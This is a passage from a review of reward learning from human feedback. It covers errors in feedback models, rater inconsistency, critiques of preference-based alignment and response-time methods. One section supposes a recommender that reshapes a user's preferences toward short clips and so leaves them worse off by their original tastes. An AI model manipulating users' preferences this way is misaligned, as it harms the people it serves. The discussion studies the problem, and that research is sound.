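The experiment used one simulated task and one model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also treated Bradley–Terry scores as probabilities of events, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do. But the cube example is simple enough to show that the problem is real, and anyone who trains a forecasting model on comparisons should check for it.

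### Which assumptions do the most damage

The table starts with assumptions where even a small error can make the learned reward badly wrong, and ends with one where an error leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The order is partly a judgement, because worst-case theorems can't be compared directly with averages over simulations. There is little human data, and almost none of it directly measures the damage to the reward.

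| Wrong assumption | Damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator never makes a mistake | Any departure from the model can change which policies look best | Theorem |
| The discount factor, or what follows each action | Unlimited in the worst case, even for tiny errors; small when only one number was unknown | Theorem for the worst case, simulation for the small errors |
| The options the person could choose from | Catastrophic in some cases | Simulation |
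| Systematic biases are only noise | Sometimes worse than not learning at all | Simulation; in human data from ten people, the error fell as the model improved |
| Everyone wants the same thing | The policy can miss much of the average benefit available | Theorem |
| Raters pay equal attention to every pair | The ranking of answers can reverse | Theorem; human data show that attention varies |
| Judges favour the more probable outcome | 33 to 43% of probability on outcomes that don't occur, with the top prediction mostly intact | Simulation |
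| People judge clips by partial return, not regret | Usually little, occasionally endless loops | Simulation; human data favour regret |
| The link function is logistic | Small for similar curves, larger for very different ones | Simulation |
| The value of β, if it is the same for every choice | None to the ranking of policies | Theorem |

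## Do people hold the preferences they report, and can better questions help?

In all the feedback models so far, a stable reward lies behind a rater's answers, however much noise, bias or inattention distorts them. Behavioural scientists have doubted for sixty years that people have such stable preferences, especially on questions they have never had a reason to think through.

### Answers without an opinion

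In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers hardly correlated, as if many people had picked at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, according to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which applies this research to RLHF. When a survey adds the option "I don't know", the answers change dramatically.

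People with relevant views may still lack a ready-made preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that they often construct one when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein reported preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they evaluate both on a scale. Suppose gamble A offers a 90% chance of \$10 and gamble B a 10% chance of \$90. Someone might choose A for its good odds, then price B higher because a question about money draws attention to the prize.

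Reversals cause problems for a program that combines comparisons with ratings. If 70% of people choose A over B and 70% rate B above A, the log odds in favor of A are 0.85 in the comparisons and −0.85 in the ratings. A program that treats both as noisy measurements of the same reward will estimate that the gambles are equally good, and more data will reduce the uncertainty of that estimate.

Wording also affects the preferences people report. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations about political topics and answer from those that come to mind. If 60% of someone's considerations favour a policy and they answer from one at random each time, they will give the same answer twice 52% of the time. Someone with no opinion who tosses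 a coin will do so 50% of the time, so the two are very hard to tell apart.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds. They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In 44 cases, the same person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Share of the 44 cases |
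|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | a judgement that depends on what comes to mind | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | confusion or careless reading | a reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
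| Genuine preference | a real view, though here an unsettled one | a reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

These shares describe inconsistent scores only, so they don't show that most feedback is empty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, probably rest on stable preferences. They also sorted the inconsistent scores into kinds partly by content. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, a result that follows largely from the method. Their matching also didn't rule out differences in the earlier conversation, which might make a low score for a greeting reasonable.

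It is unclear how common the problem is. In the paper's main count, 20% of closely matching pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart, but the share was 55% in a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, PluriHarms, to test whether wording affects people's scores. For this dataset, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests. Two of the requests were for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One involved overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the other involved manipulating "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown. One person gave the first request a score of 100 and the second a score of 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

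One of these pairs is only loosely equivalent, since one question asked about the usual degrees of Goldman Sachs executives and the other asked where the chief executive studied. The other two pairs are more informative. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, the average scores were 80 and 65. Averaging over many people removed the effect of wording for the app questions but left a large effect for the reactor prompts.

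### What the filter removed

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filter did not use repeated questions, however. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

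A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as between themes, which the paper takes as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But suppose someone scores five privacy prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because some are worse than others. If their other scores are spread equally widely, the ratio is about 1, even if they would give the same scores next month. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 100 gets a ratio of zero for that theme.

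This makes it hard to interpret the finding that raters with low ratios scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. They may have firmer values, or they may draw fewer distinctions within a theme. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters. In an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels were drawn from the more consistent half of raters and 11 when they were drawn from the less consistent half, but the appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The study also didn't test panels from a randomly chosen half, which would show how many verdicts change by chance. The result shows that the choice of raters matters for small panels. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the filter improves a reward model.

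### How much a noise model can absorb

Random utility models already allow for people changing their answers. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a modest advantage of 1.10, and training on that is defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. The answers to the two questions about the app fit the same description, since people's shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled.

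The reactor prompts don't fit it. Adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 15-point gap, and a reward model that takes the prompt as input could learn the effect of the wording as if it were part of people's values. A developer could add a term for wording to the model, but someone would first have to decide which prompts are the same request in different words.

Non-attitudes cause a different problem. A model could set a rater's rationality parameter to zero on questions where the rater has no opinion, but the votes would look the same as votes on two equally good answers. This confusion is harmless for greetings, but if the answers are about abortion, a developer might take an even split as evidence that people find both acceptable, when many had never considered how a chatbot should handle the subject.

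Repeating questions helps check whether raters' answers are stable, and it can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, with at least 20 others in between, which would add \$250 to a \$5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to expose large swings on a 100-point scale, but not to identify non-attitudes in simple comparisons. With 20 repeats, a rater who chooses at random is hard to distinguish from one who picks the better answer 75% of the time, because the first will match their earlier answers about 10 times and the second about 12.5 times, each give or take 2.

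Repeating a question also can't reveal that raters understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. If the developer personalises the chatbot for these two raters, the developer will be treating a vague instruction as a difference in values.

### Whether preferences are the right target

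Some philosophers and computer scientists think even stable, well-measured preferences would be the wrong thing to train on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must do so, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many should satisfy their combined preferences.

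They mainly argue that a preference contains too little information. It ranks one option above another without giving a reason, so a program can't infer how the preference extends to new cases. A rater might prefer a blunt reply because it is honest or because it is short. These reasons lead to different choices when an honest reply takes three paragraphs.

They also argue that some options are not comparable. Suppose someone must choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a rich one with no political freedom, and can't say that either is better. A utility function would have to treat this as a tie, and a tie should break as soon as one option improves slightly. But an extra \$100 in the rich country would probably not make them prefer it. If an interface forces them to choose anyway, the Bradley–Terry model will treat their choice as evidence of a difference in reward.

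Tan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages: people evaluate the options by separate standards, weigh the standards against each other where they can, and then decide. For the AI, they would replace preferences with norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those norms.

This proposal would change what developers ask raters, but they would still need a feedback model. Someone must still judge whether a reply meets the standard of a good assistant, and that judgement can depend on wording, attention and mood as much as a preference can. People who disagree about values will also disagree about norms, so the hard choices move to the negotiation over norms. The advantage is that a norm can be written down and disputed openly, which is difficult with a reward hidden in a network. Tan and colleagues still allow reward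 learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and much current use of RLHF arguably fits that description.

### Preferences that change through use

A rater can also truly hold a preference when reporting it and hold a different one a year later, partly because of the AI. Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values. They argue that interacting with AI can reshape these layers and that measuring a preference is itself an intervention.

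Suppose a user rates their enjoyment of long articles at 3 and short clips at 2. After a month of mostly clips, they rate clips at 4 and articles at 1. A program that maximises reported enjoyment will recommend clips, because the user will eventually rate them 4. By the user's original tastes, the program has made things worse, since it replaced articles rated 3 with clips rated 2. Both sets of ratings may be accurate, so a better model of the rater would not determine which set should count.

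Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how preferences develop. For example, the person should endorse any change on reflection, and the change should not come from manipulation. But the system may also have produced that endorsement, so someone has to decide which changes count as growth and which as manipulation.

Some of their evidence is also compatible with fixed preferences. A person who plans to wait for \$110 and then takes \$100 today may be using the same hyperbolic discount formula throughout, and a person who wants food only when hungry can have the same utility function before and after getting hungry. Their review adds that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The danger is probably greatest for AI companions, recommendation systems and other products that people use for months on subjects where their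 views are unsettled. It is much smaller for a rater who checks whether code runs.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

If a formula describes people badly, a developer can change the formula or try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer, using the delivery-van game. They taught participants what everything in the game was worth, then tried to make their comparisons follow either partial return, which adds up the rewards in a clip, or regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones.

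They used three interventions. The first showed participants each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. The second taught participants to calculate one of these scores and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another.

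Two follow-up experiments made the task more realistic. In one, participants learned the scoring rule in the van game and then judged clips from a different game about a spaceship. In the other, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, so luck mattered. One group in that second experiment saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to get them to judge by the change in expected return.

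| Intervention | Target | Participants, with and without it | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | partial return | 39 and 42 | yes | yes |
| Score on screen | regret | 43 and 42 | yes | yes |
| Training | partial return | 10 and 10 | yes | no, it got worse |
| Training | regret | 10 and 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | 10 and 10 | yes | yes |
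| Training, then a new game | regret | 10 and 10 | no | yes |
| New question | partial return | 9 and 9 | slightly | yes |
| New question | regret | 9 and 9 | no clear effect | yes |
| New question, with luck | change in expected return | 10 and 10 | no clear effect | yes |
| New question, with luck | regret | 10 and 10 | no clear effect | mixed |

Participants trained to judge by partial return did so, but the rewards learned from their answers produced worse driving than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of partial return. Even when raters follow the formula perfectly, their answers can leave important rewards undetermined.

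Training people to base their preferences on regret did not carry over to the spaceship game, where participants reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. Untrained people's preferences also fit regret fairly well already, which left less room to improve. The question meant to make preferences fit the change in expected return had a significant effect only on their fit to regret. A developer who rewrites a question therefore needs to test the new wording's effect.

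The display can't work in real training, because it requires the true reward that the developer is trying to learn. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Their statistical tests counted each comparison as a separate data point, although each person supplied dozens, so one unusual participant could strongly affect the results. Still, changing the question takes so little effort that even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

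### What the time of a choice reveals

Developers can also learn more from the same question by recording how long people take. Psychologists explain the link between choices and time with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it is strong enough to decide. The evidence after time $\tau$ is

$$E_\tau = v\tau + W_\tau$$

where the drift $v$ is the strength of the preference for A over B, and $W_\tau$ is random noise that averages zero. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches $b$ and B when it reaches $-b$. A cautious person has a larger $b$.

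Let $Z$ be 1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B, and let $T$ be the time the choice takes. At that moment the evidence is $bZ$. Since the noise averages zero, the average evidence must equal the drift times the average time:

$$b\,\mathbb{E}[Z] = v\,\mathbb{E}[T], \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = b\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The model also gives $P(A) = \sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of $2bv$. Ignoring the times therefore leads back to the standard model. With $b = 1$, the predictions are:

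| Strength of preference, $v$ | Choices of A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices hardly change between the last two rows, but the response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful when nearly everyone agrees, because choices are least informative then. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are added. For a single pair, their formulas imply that learning from choices alone takes about 7 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision when $v$ is 2, and 186 times as many when it is 4.

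Nobody knows the true average time for each pair of answers, so dividing average choices by average times directly would be sensitive to estimation errors. Sawarni and colleagues start with rough estimates of the reward and the time, then fit the final reward with a loss function in which small errors in those estimates nearly cancel. The method beat training on choices alone in simulations and in a partly simulated test with images.

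Human data support the basic idea. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits, which is 350 times as much but still very little. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, reviews evidence that people themselves infer the strength of preferences from response times, for instance when they bargain, but warns that the relationship is complicated.

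### Quick clicks from people who disagree

Response times could also help with groups whose members want different things. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, developed a method for estimating preferences from choices and response times, and pointed out that many old experiments have the time stamps it needs. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the idea to anonymous raters who each make a single choice.

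Take the earlier example in which 60% of users favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 4. With $b = 1$, the drifts are 1 and −2. The majority takes 0.76 units of time on average and the minority 0.48, so the stronger preference shows in the quicker clicks. Simply dividing the group's average choice by its average time gives 0.11 in favour of A, which is still the wrong sign. The method instead gives every click a weight $w_b(T)$, designed so that for any person

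$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,w_b(T)] = v$$

Clicks after 0.25, 0.5 and 1 units of time have weights of 3, 1 and 0.16. Since the weighted clicks average to $v$ for each kind of person, they average to the mean preference for the whole group, which is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 here. B wins, as it should by average utility. If the drift-diffusion model is right, unlimited data of this kind remove the loss of average utility that no method based on single comparisons can avoid.

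The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and \$10 later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated average preference had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. The angle between the estimate and the target fell from about 6.5 to 3.6 degrees. This is a real improvement, but the standard method already handled this problem well, and the test provides little evidence about chatbot answers.

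The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If a rater's threshold is half the assumed one, the formula for $v$ doubles the estimated strength of their preferences, so hasty people would get extra influence. This is a form of the old problem of comparing utility between people. Votes lack a common scale, and the assumption of equal caution supplies one. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time.

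Reading time is another obstacle to using decision times for chatbots. If the measured time includes one unit of reading, a preference of strength 2 would be estimated as 0.65. The preference between two long legal analyses would therefore look weaker than an equal preference between two short poems, merely because the analyses take longer to read. A developer could estimate reading time from the length and difficulty of the text, but errors in that estimate could easily be larger than the differences in decision time.

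### What the UK is asking researchers to find out

The UK's AI Security Institute lists human error among the research priorities of its Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether training improves when developers give more weight to confident judgements, pool several raters, let raters discuss an answer first or give them more time, though more time per answer means fewer answers. It also asks how raters use AI assistants, since they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice uncritically.

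One of its remarks complicates the use of response times. Ideally, people should decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is very hard, because further thought is wasted in either case. A quick click may mean either a strong preference or a sensible decision to give up. Asking raters how confident they are could help separate the two.

The agenda assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory establish, even if the rater can't see it. This assumption suits code and factual claims. The agenda gives less guidance for the goldfish poems or for political neutrality, where the rater may be making up the standard while answering.

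### Measuring a preference or making one

Shaping raters' answers can improve measurement, depending on what was wrong with the answers. Pointing out a hidden security hole gives raters a fact that bears on values they already have. Asking about "better decision-making" gets raters to judge decisions instead of outcomes, which is an improvement if the program treats their answers as judgements of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking about both outcomes and decisions, because a rater can prefer winning a lottery to losing it and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake.

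The experimenters could check the result because they had told participants what the rewards were. Researchers have no known answer to check against when they ask about people's own values, and consistency is a poor substitute. If a developer trained raters always to prefer the longer answer, the raters would agree with each other, repeat their choices months later and ignore changes in wording. They would pass nearly every test for a genuine preference, even though their choices would reveal nothing about what they want.

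Better evidence would come from outside the training. Developers could show raters a plain description of their earlier choices and ask whether they stand by them, or check whether those choices predict which answers people go on to use. Neither test is decisive; people may defend a choice because they made it, for example. But raters who had merely learned to prefer longer answers would probably fail both.

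A clearer question can't recover a preference that raters never had. If the instructions tell raters to prefer replies that admit uncertainty, their choices mostly show which replies admit uncertainty. Those choices can be good training data, but they reflect the developer's preference, and the developer should have to defend it as their own.
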